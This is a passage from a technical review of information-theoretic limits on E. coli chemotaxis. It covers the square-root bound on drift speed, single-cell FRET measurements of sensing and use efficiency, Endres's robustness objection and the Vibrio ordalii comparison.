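The square root appears because drift is proportional to the strength of the response, while information is proportional to its square. Doubling the maximum drift speed takes four times the information. At 0.04 bits per second the maximum is 12% of run speed, and at a sixteenth of that rate, 0.0025, it is 3%. The first hundredth of a bit per second raises the maximum by 1.4 micrometres per second, and the next raises it by less than 0.6. With a given sensory system, halving the steepness of a shallow gradient cuts the information to a quarter and therefore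 the maximum drift speed to a half.

The formula can't be extended to one bit per run, where it would give a drift of 54% of run speed, because the response needed would make the tumble rate negative for cells heading up the gradient. At about 0.19 bits per second, where the formula gives a drift of 27%, the best response already reduces the tumble rate to zero for a cell heading straight up the gradient. The approximations assume small ε and become inaccurate at information rates well below that.

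### A shorter form

A simpler version of the bound leaves out the details of tumbling. Without a gradient, the cell's random walk spreads it out like a diffusing particle, with a coefficient D_cell of about 160 square micrometres per second for the parameters above. According to Mattingly, Emonet and Machta, in *Bounding Information flow in E. Coli chemotaxis*, climbing at speed v_d takes an information rate of at least v_d²/(2D_cell) nats per second. With I in bits per second,

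v_d² ≤ 2 D_cell × ln 2 × I

In a time t, a random walk typically carries the cell a distance of √(2D_cell t), while drift carries it v_d t. These distances are equal after 2D_cell/v_d² seconds. Multiplying this time by the minimum information rate gives exactly one nat, or 1.44 bits, whatever the drift speed. A cell therefore needs at least 1.44 bits by the time its progress up the gradient matches its random wandering. At 0.01 bits per second, acquiring that much information takes at least 144 seconds and more than a hundred runs, during which the cell drifts about 0.2 millimetres.

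This version is useful for scaling but not for exact constants. For the typical cell it gives a maximum drift of 6.7% of run speed instead of 6.1%, and for a cell with F = 1 the maximum drift it gives is too high by a factor of √2. Endres uses it similarly in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, to connect physical limits to measurable behaviour rather than to replace detailed models.

Endres also argues there that noise in the cell's internal signal doesn't change its average drift in a shallow gradient, because the noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and these effects cancel. This seems to conflict with the bound, because if noise doesn't slow the cell down, it is hard to see how a lack of information could.

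The cancellation works for a response of fixed strength, whereas the bound concerns the best response available. Noise limits the strength of that response, because a cell can amplify its internal signal only until the fluctuations push the tumble rate to zero. If most of the fluctuations are noise, halving the noise lets the cell double both its response and its drift. It also quadruples the information in a weak signal, so drift again grows as the square root of information. Both results can therefore be correct, and a cell with a noisy signal may drift just as fast as a quieter cell that responds no more strongly.

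### What the bound assumes

The square-root law applies only in a shallow gradient. The formulas for drift and information keep only the leading terms in ε, and the factor of 1/3 requires headings to be almost evenly spread. In a steep gradient, the cell spends much more time heading up than down.

The bound assumes that responding to the gradient hardly changes the statistics of the cell's movement, although the action-to-sensing flow itself is not small. According to *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, this feedback is negligible in shallow gradients. *Feedback between motion and sensation provides nonlinear boost in run-and-tumble navigation* (Long, Zucker and Emonet, 2017) describes a stronger feedback, in which moving up the gradient suppresses tumbling, which keeps the cell moving up and increases its drift further. The signals then depend on how well the cell is already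 climbing, so calculations based on a cell that ignores the gradient no longer apply. Das and ten Wolde, and Chen and colleagues, have since developed theories that include the action-to-sensing flow.

**A static, nearly uniform gradient.** The signal carries information about the cell's heading only if the cell's own movement causes most of the change in concentration. Suppose the concentration were also rising everywhere by 1% per second, several times the rise from swimming straight up a gradient of 0.1 per millimetre. The signal would then be positive whichever way the cell swam, and information about the rise would count towards I without helping the cell climb. According to Locsei, a gradient can be treated as static and uniform if the concentration at a fixed point changes much more slowly than it does for a swimming cell, and if the gradient stays about the same over the distance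 a cell covers before losing its direction, roughly 25 micrometres here.

A moving wave of attractant can break the first condition. *Bacterial Chemotaxis in a Traveling Wave Attractant Environment* (2025) reports that drift then depends on the wave's speed. When the wave moves very slowly or very fast, runs to the left and right last equally long. A formula containing only the cell's information rate and swimming parameters can't account for this dependence.

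The square-root law treats drift speed as the cell's only goal, but a cell that has found a peak in concentration needs to stay there, and a high drift speed may carry it past. Das and ten Wolde model this task and measure performance as one divided by the variance of the cell's position around the peak. In shallow gradients, this measure is proportional to the sensing-to-action flow, not to its square root. Their cell also senses direction across its body, so the change of goal may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the square-root law applies to a particular task done in a particular way, and another goal could make different information relevant.

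**The model cell controls only when it tumbles.** It can't choose its new heading, change its speed or vary the length of its tumbles in response to the signal. If it could steer, information would affect its direction as well as its timing, and the formula for F would no longer describe how it turns information into drift. Bounds for arbitrary agents need an approach that doesn't start from runs and tumbles.

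## Measurements of information and speed in E. coli

To find out how close a real cell comes to the speed limit, researchers need both its drift speed and its information rate. Mattingly and colleagues were the first to measure both in one organism. According to their preprint, a typical *E. coli* cell in a shallow gradient climbs at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information it acquires.

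Earlier work relied more on modelling. Clausznitzer, Micali and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Chemical Environments of Bacteria from Receptor Signaling*, combined measurements of the pathway's responses with simulations of swimming cells. They found that the conditions that maximised information also maximised drift speed. However, they assumed that evolution had matched the pathway to its surroundings, because they wanted to infer what gradients the cells normally live in. The information they calculated, often around 10 bits, was for single readings of the pathway, not a rate that could be compared with a drift speed.

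### Reading kinase activity in a single cell

Mattingly and colleagues estimated how much information about the signal reaches CheA, the kinase attached to the receptors. The data processing inequality implies that the motors cannot receive more information about the signal than CheA does.

The measurements of CheA's activity used Förster resonance energy transfer (FRET), in which one fluorescent molecule passes energy to another a few nanometres away. The cells carry a yellow fluorescent label on CheZ and a red one on the messenger protein CheY. When CheZ binds to CheY to remove its phosphate, the two labels come close together. Light that excites the yellow label then produces less yellow light and more red. CheZ soon removes phosphate as fast as CheA supplies it, so the amount of energy transfer shows how active CheA is, with a delay of a few tenths of a second.

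Most earlier FRET experiments on bacterial chemotaxis pooled the light from hundreds or thousands of cells, which hid the differences between cells and the fluctuations within each one. Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues (2017), in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, developed a version that could follow up to about 100 single cells at once. They chose yellow and red labels to avoid blue light, which damages the cells and acts as a repellent. To put all cells on the same scale, experimenters add enough attractant to turn the kinases off, then remove it to turn them fully on, and express activity as a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on).

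### The three measurements

The information rate depends on the signals that a swimming cell experiences, how its kinases respond to them, and how much the kinases fluctuate on their own. Mattingly and colleagues measured all three in a background of 100 micromolar α-methyl-aspartate (MeAsp), an attractant that is similar to aspartate but that the cells cannot metabolise.

The signal comes from the cell's own velocity. Velocity varies almost the same way in a shallow gradient as in a uniform concentration, so the team filmed cells swimming without a gradient. They used about 10,000 seconds of tracks from cells that spent 89% of their time running, the median for the population. Velocity along one direction had a variance of 157 square micrometres per second squared, and its correlation with earlier values faded over about 1.2 seconds.

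**Kinase response.** The team stuck cells to the floor of a microfluidic device, a chip with fine channels that can change the MeAsp concentration around the cells in about a tenth of a second. They raised the concentration by 10% ten times and lowered it by 10% ten times, and analysed the responses of 442 cells. A 10% step shifted kinase activity by about 0.15 from its resting level of about 0.3, and the activity then returned to that level over about ten seconds. A 5% step shifted it roughly half as much, so the response was close to linear.

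FRET gave a response time of 0.22 seconds, but this included the time CheY and CheZ take to bind, so the team used a published value of 0.05 seconds for the kinase alone. This was the more cautious choice, because a faster kinase carries more information, which makes the same drift speed look less efficient. Using 0.22 seconds would have lowered the information rate by 16%.

**Kinase noise.** In another 262 cells kept at a constant concentration for about 20 minutes, kinase activity still fluctuated, with a standard deviation of 0.092 and a correlation time of about 12 seconds. These fluctuations include the effect of molecules arriving at random, but much of the noise in this pathway comes from the cell's own proteins. Keegstra and colleagues found evidence that both the random activity of the adaptation enzymes and the behaviour of the receptors and kinases contribute. *Multiple sources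 of slow activity fluctuations in a bacterial chemosensory network* (2017) also reports a contribution from slow rearrangements of receptors within their clusters.

Holding the cells still also let the experimenter control the concentrations each cell met, so all the mutual information between signal and kinase activity was sensing-to-action flow. In shallow gradients, this flow is nearly the same for a swimming cell.

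### Combining the spectra

A power spectrum shows how much of a quantity's variance comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. Let V(ω) be the spectrum of the cell's velocity up the gradient at frequency ω, and N(ω) the spectrum of the kinase noise. The kinase response multiplies the signal's power at each frequency by a factor |K(ω)|². In a shallow gradient of steepness g, the information rate is then

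I = g²/(4π ln 2) × ∫ V(ω)|K(ω)|²/N(ω) dω bits per second

where the integral covers all positive and negative frequencies. It adds up the signal-to-noise ratio in the kinase activity across those frequencies.

The integral has a simple approximate solution. The kinase response fades over about 10 seconds and the noise over about 12, so |K(ω)|² and N(ω) change with frequency in nearly the same way and their ratio is almost constant. If the kinase is also treated as responding instantly, the formula becomes

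I ≈ g²G²σ²/(4D ln 2)

Here σ² is the variance of the velocity, G is the gain (the change in kinase activity per unit change in the logarithm of concentration), and D measures how quickly noise makes the activity wander. The measured values were 1.73 for G and 0.00072 per second for D. With g in units of 1/mm, the result is 0.24g² bits per second. Mattingly and colleagues' full calculation, which includes the kinase's response time, gives (0.22 ± 0.03)g² bits per second.

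The rate is so low because noise changes the cell's kinase activity more than the gradient does. By the same numbers, a cell that swims straight up a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre for one second experiences a 0.9% rise in concentration, which changes its kinase activity by about 0.016. Noise typically changes the activity by about 0.04 in that second.

The formula assumes that signals and noise have bell-shaped distributions, but a swimming cell's signal does not. *Path Weight Sampling* (2022) tests the approximation using simulations that do not need this assumption. A model of the pathway based on published values, with 400 independent clusters of six receptors, gave about four times the measured information rate. A revised model with 9 clusters of 15 receptors reproduced the measured response and noise, and its exact information rate agreed closely with the formula. The approximation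 was accurate, and the fourfold difference came from the first model, in which random switching averaged out over too many clusters. The test can't detect errors in the measurements, because the revised model was fitted to them.

Nine clusters is surprisingly few for a cell with thousands of receptors. This may be because receptors switch together in large groups. *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity* (2026) reports evidence of strong cooperation of this kind in living cells.

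### Drift speed and use efficiency

To measure drift speed, Mattingly and colleagues used a chamber with two reservoirs one millimetre apart. One contained 100 micromolar MeAsp and the other between 10% and 49% more, which produced gradients of about 0.1 to 0.4 per millimetre. A fluorescent dye showed when each gradient was steady. They put cells in both reservoirs at the same density, since cells spreading out from one side could have appeared to be climbing the gradient. They recorded more than 100,000 seconds of tracks for each gradient.

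Drift speed rose in proportion to steepness, with a slope of 4.30 ± 0.15 micrometres per second for each 1/mm. In the steepest gradient, 0.4 per millimetre, the figures are:

- **Information rate:** 0.22 × 0.4², or about 0.035 bits per second. This is about 0.044 bits per run.
- **Highest possible drift speed:** about 11% of run speed, or 2.6 micrometres per second, from the bound for a cell with this information rate and the median swimming pattern.
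- **Actual drift speed:** 4.3 × 0.4, or about 1.7 micrometres per second.

The use efficiency is the actual speed divided by the highest possible speed. Mattingly and colleagues put it at 0.66 ± 0.05. The efficiency is the same at every steepness in their analysis because both speeds are proportional to steepness.

The team often gives the cells' information rate as about 0.01 bits per second, which cells reach at a gradient steepness of about 0.21 per millimetre. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* states that cells get about 0.01 bits per second in a "centimeter-long gradient", but at the corresponding steepness of 0.1 per millimetre, the measured coefficient gives only 0.0022 bits per second. The paper's figure is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

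A cell with a use efficiency of 0.66 climbs at 66% of the highest speed but uses only about 44% of the information in its kinase activity. This is because drift speed is proportional to the square root of the information about the current signal that reaches the motors, so the share of information used is 0.66 squared. The preprint concludes that most of the information is relevant and used for navigation, but by its own formulas the share is about 44%, give or take about 7 percentage points. The rest either concerns past signals or is lost before it reaches the motors.

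### What the experiment can and cannot show

If the measurements are right, better use of the same information could make the cell climb at most about 1.5 times as fast. A larger gain would require more information or a different swimming pattern. The experiment did not show how much more information a better sensor could provide, though the same group later estimated that the molecules arriving at the cell carry far more information than its kinases do.

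The evidence that information limits speed is indirect, because the team did not vary the amount of information cells received and measure the effect on their speed. The straight-line relation between drift and steepness is not evidence for the limit either, because models with no noise predict the same relation, as *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* points out. In that paper, Endres suggests varying the noise outside and inside the cell and measuring how drift speed changes, which would test the claim much more directly.

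The information rate and the drift speed also came from different cells. The FRET cells were an engineered strain that made labelled CheY and CheZ from added DNA, while the swimming cells came from the parent strain. If the labelled proteins made the pathway noisier or less sensitive, the measured information rate would be too low and the use efficiency too high. The error in efficiency would be smaller than the error in information, because efficiency varies inversely with the square root of the information rate. If the true information rate were 30% higher, the use efficiency would be 0.58 instead of 0.66.

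Counting total information has the opposite effect, because the measured rate includes information about past signals. If only 88% of the measured information were relevant to behaviour, comparing drift with that part alone would raise the use efficiency to about 0.70.

All the measurements used a background of 100 micromolar MeAsp, at which cells respond to relative changes in concentration. The use efficiency could differ for another attractant, or in a much weaker background where the response depends more on absolute changes. The gradients were also static and shallow, as the theory requires.

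### Differences between genetically identical cells

The value of 0.66 compares the average drift speed of a population to a bound for a cell with median properties. But genetically identical cells grown in the same flask differ considerably in sensing and swimming.

Keegstra and colleagues measured some of these differences by giving 54 cells a large dose of MeAsp. Before the dose, the standard deviation of kinase activity across cells was 23% of the mean. After it, the cells took 416 seconds on average to recover halfway to their new steady activity, with a standard deviation of 83 seconds. Measurement noise alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 35 seconds.

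Sensitivity varied much more. In cells without the adaptation enzymes, the concentration of the amino acid serine that produced half the full response varied more than tenfold. Most of this variation disappeared in cells with only one type of receptor. Ordinary cells have several types, mainly Tar, which detects aspartate and MeAsp, and Tsr, which detects serine. Keegstra and colleagues estimated the ratio of Tar to Tsr in single cells and found that it also changed as the culture grew. At about the culture density that Mattingly and colleagues used, the average ratio was 0.9, with a standard deviation about half as large. Cells in the 2021 experiment therefore probably differed in how strongly they responded to MeAsp.

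The review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* describes other causes of variation. The amounts of the adaptation enzymes CheR and CheB affect adaptation and run length, and the number of flagella affects how often a cell tumbles.

These differences affect how well cells navigate. *Non-genetic diversity modulates population performance* (2016) tracked 33,400 cells released into a chamber containing a MeAsp gradient. When the researchers grouped the cells by the fraction of time they spent tumbling, the groups' average positions moved apart over time. In *Bacterial maze runners reveal hidden diversity in chemotactic performance*, Salek, Carrara and colleagues (2019) studied genetically identical cells in a microfluidic maze of T-shaped junctions. Using a mathematical model, they concluded that the cells differed in their ability to climb gradients.

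Variation in gain alone would not greatly distort the comparison in the 2021 experiment. A cell with twice the gain and the same noise acquires four times the information, but its highest possible drift speed only doubles. If half the cells had a gain 50% above the average and half had a gain 50% below it, the population's average information rate would be 25% higher than that of a cell with average gain, but its average highest possible speed would be the same.

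Differences in swimming matter slightly more. Mattingly and colleagues calculated from the swimming parameters that, with the same response to the gradient, the median cell should drift about 9% faster than the population average. Using the median cell's expected speed would raise the use efficiency from 0.66 to about 0.72.

These corrections apply to the population as a whole, and the use efficiency of any single cell remains unknown. The tracks in the gradient lasted only 1.5 seconds on average. In that time, a cell in the steepest gradient drifts less than 3 micrometres, while its random swimming typically carries it about 16 micrometres up or down the gradient. To measure one cell's use efficiency, researchers would have to follow it for much longer and measure its kinase response and noise.

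## Measurements of E. coli against the physical limit

An *E. coli* cell climbs at about 66% of the highest speed its information allows, so it has little to gain from using that information better. It might gain much more from a better sensor. Mattingly and colleagues (*E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, *Nature Physics*, 2026) compared the information in the cell's kinase activity with the most that the molecules reaching its receptors could provide. In very shallow gradients, that maximum was about 70 times what the kinase activity carried in the best of the three backgrounds tested, and hundreds of times in the other two.

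### Aspartate at three concentrations

The experiment described in the study's last preprint, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, followed the 2021 design but used aspartate as the attractant. The team chose aspartate because the pathway responds to it more sensitively than to any other known attractant, and used background concentrations of 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar. *E. coli* consumes aspartate, so to limit changes in concentration, the team kept the cells very dilute and ran fresh solution past those in the microfluidic device.

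In each background, the signal statistics came from at least 27,000 seconds of tracks of cells with a typical run fraction. The kinase response and noise again came from single-cell FRET.

Swimming, adaptation time and noise changed little across background concentrations, but the gain rose from 0.32 at 0.1 micromolar to 2.28 at 1 micromolar and 2.51 at 10 micromolar. This fits a standard model of the receptors, in which the gain rises in proportion to concentration at first and levels off above about 0.8 micromolar.

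### Arrival noise and internal noise

The kinase activity contains both arrival noise and the cell's own internal noise. The team's formula for the information rate I in a very shallow gradient can be rearranged as

1/√I = 1/√I_arrivals + 1/√I_internal

I_arrivals is the physical sensing limit, and I_internal is the rate the kinases would achieve if internal noise were the only noise. In 1 micromolar aspartate, with the steepness g in 1/mm, I_arrivals is about 18g² bits per second and I_internal is about 0.34g². Together they give about 0.26g² bits per second, close to the 0.22g² measured in 2021 with MeAsp.

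Since drift speed is proportional to √I, the formula can also be used to calculate how much each kind of noise slows the cell. Without arrival noise, a cell could climb at most 14% faster, while without internal noise it could climb about eight times as fast. At the frequencies typical of the cell's turning, the internal noise has about 50 times the power of the arrival noise.

The table compares the three backgrounds in very shallow gradients. The rates are calculated from the measured gains, using the 1 micromolar values of the noise and swimming parameters for all three backgrounds.

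| Background aspartate | Gain | Physical sensing limit (bits per second) | Information in kinase activity (bits per second) | Sensing efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 micromolar | 0.32 | 1.8g² | 0.006g² | 0.3% |
| 1 micromolar | 2.28 | 18g² | 0.26g² | 1.4% |
| 10 micromolar | 2.51 | 180g² | 0.37g² | 0.2% |

The physical limit rises in proportion to concentration because more molecules arrive. At low concentrations, the cell's information rises faster because the gain is rising too. Once the gain levels off, extra molecules hardly increase the cell's information. Sensing efficiency therefore peaks near 1 micromolar, where the team measured 1.4 ± 0.2%. The paper describes the gap as "two orders of magnitude", which is a fair average, though the gap is somewhat smaller at the peak and larger elsewhere.

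Efficiency also rises with steepness, reaching about 10% at 0.4 per millimetre, although the cell's sensor is no better there. Between 0.05 and 0.4 per millimetre, the information in the kinase activity rises about 60-fold, nearly in proportion to g², while the limit rises about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32 bits per second. In the steeper gradient, an ideal cell already captures about a fifth of the variance in its signal, so further improvement is slower.

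These values describe a typical cell. The team could not measure swimming, response and noise in the same cell, so they estimated the spread among cells by assuming that the three vary independently. On that assumption, a cell at the 95th percentile is about five times closer to the limit than a typical cell, which would put its sensing efficiency at roughly 7% in the best background. If the more sensitive cells also tend to be noisier, the true spread is narrower.

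*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* assumes that every molecule reaching the receptors influences the kinases, that the kinases respond instantly, and that the cell adds no further noise at frequencies too high for FRET to detect. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the cell's true efficiency is lower than estimated. Only the possible double counting of returning molecules could have made the estimate too low, and correcting it would raise the efficiency by far less than 70-fold.

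### Sensing poorly and navigating well

A sensing efficiency of 1.4% and a use efficiency of 66% are compatible because they measure different steps. The cell fails to acquire most of the information that the molecules carry, and then makes good use of the little it has. The speeds combine as

actual speed / ideal speed = √(sensing efficiency) × use efficiency

where the ideal cell swims like *E. coli* but loses no information. The square root softens the loss considerably: a cell with 1% of the available information can still reach a tenth of the ideal speed.

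In a gradient of 0.05 per millimetre in 1 micromolar aspartate, the arriving molecules carry 0.025 bits per second, enough for a drift of up to 2.2 micrometres per second. The kinase activity carries about 0.00065 bits per second, which lowers the maximum to 0.35 micrometres per second. If the use efficiency is the same as in MeAsp, the cell drifts at about 0.23 micrometres per second, a tenth of the speed the arriving molecules would allow. Nobody has measured the use efficiency in aspartate, so this drift speed is the least certain of the figures.

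The team tested whether drift speed scales with the square root of information rate by simulating ideal cells and cells with *E. coli*'s measured response and noise, in gradients with steepness from 0.05 to 0.4 per millimetre. The ratio of the two cells' drift speeds agreed well with the square root of the ratio of their information rates. At 0.4 per millimetre, where *E. coli*'s sensing efficiency is about 10%, the ideal cell drifts only about three times as fast as the simulated *E. coli*.

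In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, Endres summarises the result as cells using only about 1% of the available information. This merges two steps, acquiring information and using it. The kinases acquire about 1% of the available information, and the 2021 measurements imply that behaviour then uses about 44% of what the kinases carry.

### The case of Vibrio ordalii

The claim that *Vibrio ordalii* senses within a factor of about six of the limit seems to conflict with these results. In *Bacteria push the limits of chemotactic precision to navigate dynamic chemical gradients*, Brumley, Carrara and colleagues (2019) filled a small chamber with chemically caged glutamate, which the cells could not detect. They then used a pulse of light to release some of it at the centre, imitating the nutrients that spill from a bursting plankton cell. Over 20 minutes they recorded more than a million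 cell tracks. Cells drifted towards the centre only within a ring, which spread outwards and eventually disappeared. Close to the centre the gradient was too weak to detect above the noise, and far away the cells met too few molecules to detect it.

The team then simulated cells that estimate the rate of change of concentration every 0.1 seconds. Each estimate had a random error equal to a multiple of the smallest error that Mora and Wingreen's limit allows in that time. A multiple of 6.6, which is the factor of about six, reproduced the drift for three pulses that differed 25-fold in size, with an average error of about 1% of swimming speed.

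Part of the disagreement arises because the figures use different scales. The 6.6 figure is a ratio of standard deviations, whereas the information in a weak signal depends on the variance. Squaring 6.6 gives 44, so a cell with this error would acquire about 2.3% of the information available to an ideal cell that also made a separate estimate every 0.1 seconds. That is not much better than *E. coli*'s 1.4%.

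The rest of the disagreement concerns the 0.1 seconds. Brumley and colleagues chose it because the cell needs about that long to pass a signal along its pathway, and because a comparison has to fit within a run, and some runs last only 0.12 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues let the ideal cell average for 0.45 seconds instead, which raises the limit about 90-fold. This factor is also for variance, so it multiplies the 44, not the 6.6. On the scale that Brumley and colleagues used, it is a factor of about 9.5.

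A shortfall of 90 is probably too large, though neither paper corrects it for averaging. The simulated *V. ordalii* cells average successive 0.1-second estimates in an internal memory that lasts about 1.3 seconds. Averaging the 4.5 estimates that fit into 0.45 seconds recovers a factor of 4.5, which reduces the shortfall to about 20. Brumley and colleagues' refits support this. With windows of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, the best multiples were 3, 6.6 and 13, almost exactly in proportion to the window. Averaging would produce that pattern, while without it the multiples should have been nearer 2.3, 6.6 and 19. Brumley and colleagues instead attribute the weaker dependence on window length to compensation by another fitted parameter. Extending the proportion to 0.45 seconds gives a multiple of about 30, or roughly 0.1% of the available information.

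*V. ordalii* therefore seems to be far from the limit with either correction, but it may still be a better sensor than *E. coli*. The limit used for *V. ordalii* assumes a cell that absorbs molecules over its entire surface, not only at a receptor cluster. Measured against that limit, *E. coli*'s sensing efficiency would be about 50 times lower, around 0.03%. The comparison is rough because the fitted error for *V. ordalii* includes noise from every step between the receptors and the motors.

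### Endres's objection

Endres accepted the measurement in a commentary for *Nature Physics*, calling the study "compelling", but suggested that cells may not need more information than they have. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* contains the derivation behind the claim that noise leaves average drift unchanged. In a shallow gradient, the average run at an angle θ to the gradient lasts

τ₀(1 + αg cos θ)

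where τ₀ is the usual run time and α is the strength of the response. Averaging over all directions in two dimensions, and giving longer runs more weight, yields a drift of αg/2 times the swimming speed.

Endres then adds noise by replacing g with g + η, where η is a random error that is as often positive as negative. Averaged over many runs, the terms containing η cancel, so the drift is still αg/2. The errors don't cancel in this way for an amoeba that estimates the direction of the gradient and moves that way, because an error to either side turns it off course.

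Endres supports the argument with measurements of *E. coli*'s drift. Over a wide range of concentrations, drift depends on the gradient's steepness but hardly on the concentration itself, even though arrival noise is relatively smaller when more molecules arrive. When drift is plotted against the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, different gradients give different curves. They would give the same curve if arrival noise set the speed. Endres concludes that low information efficiency need not mean poor navigation, and that evolution may have favoured a simple, robust strategy over one that transmits as much information as possible. Endres also notes that the derivation holds only to first order in g and for independent, symmetric noise. It may fail in steep gradients or when noise persists, as when adaptation is slow.

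The algebra is correct, but it holds α fixed. Noise limits how far a cell can usefully raise α before its tumble rate reaches zero.

Neither Endres nor Mattingly and colleagues estimate how close *E. coli* is to this ceiling, but the published measurements allow a rough estimate. In the 2021 experiment, cells drifted at 1.7 micrometres per second in a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre. To drift that fast, a cell heading straight up the gradient must tumble about 28% less often than usual. Yet even the best possible reading of its kinase activity would share only about 3% of its variance with the true signal, and the rest would be noise. A response strong enough to produce the observed drift would therefore make the tumble rate fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 90% of its average. Doubling the response would hold the rate at zero much of the time, so the drift would less than double.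 Nearly all of these fluctuations come from noise, so they would be about as large in a shallower gradient.

This estimate uses a linear formula at the edge of its range and takes the drift and the noise from different cells. Still, it suggests that *E. coli* already responds about as strongly as is useful given its noise, and that less noise in the pathway would allow a stronger response and a faster climb. In Das and ten Wolde's model of a different kind of navigator, the best response strength also rises as sensory noise falls.

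The evidence about concentration does not favour either view. If internal noise dominates, extra molecules give the cell little extra information, and drift should hardly depend on concentration once the gain has levelled off. Endres acknowledges this interpretation but prefers robustness as the explanation.

Endres also cites Brumley and colleagues as finding that drift varies by only a few percent across a wide range of noise. The nearest figure in their results is the 1% average error, which measures how well the model fits the data. But when they ran simulations with the error multiple set to 1, 6.6 and 100, the cells' ability to gather around the nutrient pulse depended strongly on it. This is probably because run length in their model levels off when the internal signal is large, so strong noise weakens the average response. Endres's linear formula does not include this effect.

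Reducing the noise alone would not show which view is right, since both predict little change in average drift while the response stays the same. Researchers would also have to vary the strength of the response and test whether cells with less noise benefit from a stronger one.

### Possible reasons for the loss

Endres's wider point, that evolution may not have favoured the best possible sensor, does not depend on the cancellation of noise. Mattingly and colleagues list several reasons why *E. coli* might acquire so little information, but their experiment does not test these reasons.

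One possible explanation for the low sensing efficiency is that the cell has to work over a wide range of concentrations. When the background concentration is high, the cell avoids saturating its receptors by responding less to each additional molecule, but its internal noise stays the same. This accounts for the drop in efficiency from 1.4% to 0.2% between 1 and 10 micromolar. It is a less convincing explanation for why efficiency is only 1.4% at the concentration that suits the cell best.

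The cell also has to detect many other substances, including other amino acids, sugars and peptides. Its receptor types share the same clusters, so each type weakens the response to the others' attractants. The aspartate receptor, Tar, makes up about half of the receptors of the two main types in cells grown to the density used in 2021. If a cell with only Tar had twice the gain and the same noise, its sensing efficiency would rise from 1.4% to about 5%, still 20-fold below the physical limit.

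Amplification may account for more of the loss. The motors switch direction partly at random, so only a strong signal has much effect on them. Dense clusters of receptors and kinases produce a strong signal by switching together in response to a few molecules, but they may also switch together by chance. Avgidis (2025), in a doctoral thesis based on single-cell FRET, reports that receptor clusters switch between two states even without a stimulus, and that cooperation close to a critical point allows them to respond strongly without becoming slow. If the same cooperation produces both the amplification and the noise, the cell can't easily reduce the noise without losing amplification.

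Greater accuracy may also require too many resources. According to NWO (2015), the Dutch research council, researchers found that a cell's sensing precision depends on whichever is scarcest of three resources: time, energy and the proteins that store past measurements. In the best design all three are equally limiting, and the researchers found that *E. coli*'s network follows this rule. This suggests that the cell doesn't waste resources on sensing, but not that resource demands explain why it devotes so few to sensing. The square-root law makes that explanation more plausible. If the cell reduced its internal noise by averaging over more independent clusters, its information would rise at most in proportion to their number, so doubling its speed would take at least four times as many clusters. Amplification may need energy as well, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

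*E. coli* may also have evolved for tasks other than climbing quickly, such as staying near a peak. Endres mentions a proposal by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola that bacteria follow a generalist's strategy that maximizes their minimum uptake across all the concentration profiles they might meet. Some noise may be useful because internal fluctuations occasionally produce very long runs, which could help a cell search for scattered patches of food. A cell selected for any of these would not necessarily have the best sensor for a steady, shallow gradient.

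The last explanation is that laboratory strains of *E. coli* have been selected in steep gradients. Researchers have long selected them for chemotaxis by letting whole populations spread through a medium. As the cells consume the attractant, they create gradients of 1 per millimetre or steeper and follow them outwards. A poor sensor is much less of a handicap in gradients that steep. Extending the formulas to 1 per millimetre, beyond the range where they strictly apply, gives a sensing efficiency of about 30% in 1 micromolar aspartate. Such selection would do little to improve sensing in gradients ten times shallower, where the cell performs worst against the limit.

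The team suggests measuring information rates in individual cells and in mutants to separate these explanations. If even one cell came close to the physical limit, the pathway's basic design could not be what keeps the others further from it, and resource demands or competing tasks would become more likely causes. The estimate of 7% for the 95th percentile does not settle this because it is based on measurements from different cells.

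## Experiments on cells that sense direction across their bodies

Amoebae and white blood cells, which use spatial sensing, steer by pushing out the membrane on one side and crawling that way. Such a cell needs information about an angle, the direction in which the concentration rises most steeply. Researchers can calculate how many bits about that angle a cell needs for each decision, but comparing these figures with the bacterial rates also requires knowing how often the cell decides.

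### The least information for a given accuracy

Andrews and Iglesias (2007), in *An Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Optimal Gradient Sensing Response of Cells*, applied rate-distortion theory to this problem. In their model the gradient points at an angle θ_s and the cell responds at an angle θ_r. The penalty for each response is

d = ½(1 − cos(θ_r − θ_s))

which is 0 for the right direction and 1 for the opposite one. If the average penalty is D, the chemotactic index is 1 − 2D.

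To find the least mutual information between θ_s and θ_r for each value of D, they used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess step by step. The guess, q(θ_r), is how often the cell responds in each direction overall. A fixed number β sets how heavily errors count against bits. The algorithm then alternates two steps:

1. For each source direction, make the probability of each response proportional to q(θ_r) × e^(−βd).
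2. Replace q(θ_r) with the average of these probabilities over all source directions.

When the numbers stop changing, they give the best response for that β, and other values of β give the rest of the curve.

If the source is equally likely to be in any direction, the first step already gives the answer, which is a bell-shaped spread of responses around the true direction. The table shows the requirement calculated from these definitions. The last column assumes that the cell starts with a rough estimate of the direction, with a standard deviation of 45°.

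| Chemotactic index | Average penalty D | Bits needed, direction unknown | Bits needed, direction roughly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 1.18 | about 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.73 | about 0.8 |

One bit of information is enough for an index of about 0.75. When the index is small, the information required is about 1.44 bits times the square of the index, so the index grows as the square root of the information, as a bacterium's drift does.

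In simulations, Andrews and Iglesias had the cell choose a heading every 20 seconds. At that interval, an index of 0.6 requires about 0.03 bits per second. *E. coli* acquires slightly more than that in a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre, yet drifts at only about 8% of its run speed. The simulated amoeba uses each bit more effectively because it can choose its heading and keep it for 20 seconds. However, the interval is a modelling choice, and a cell that had to choose more often would need more bits per second.

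### What prior knowledge is worth

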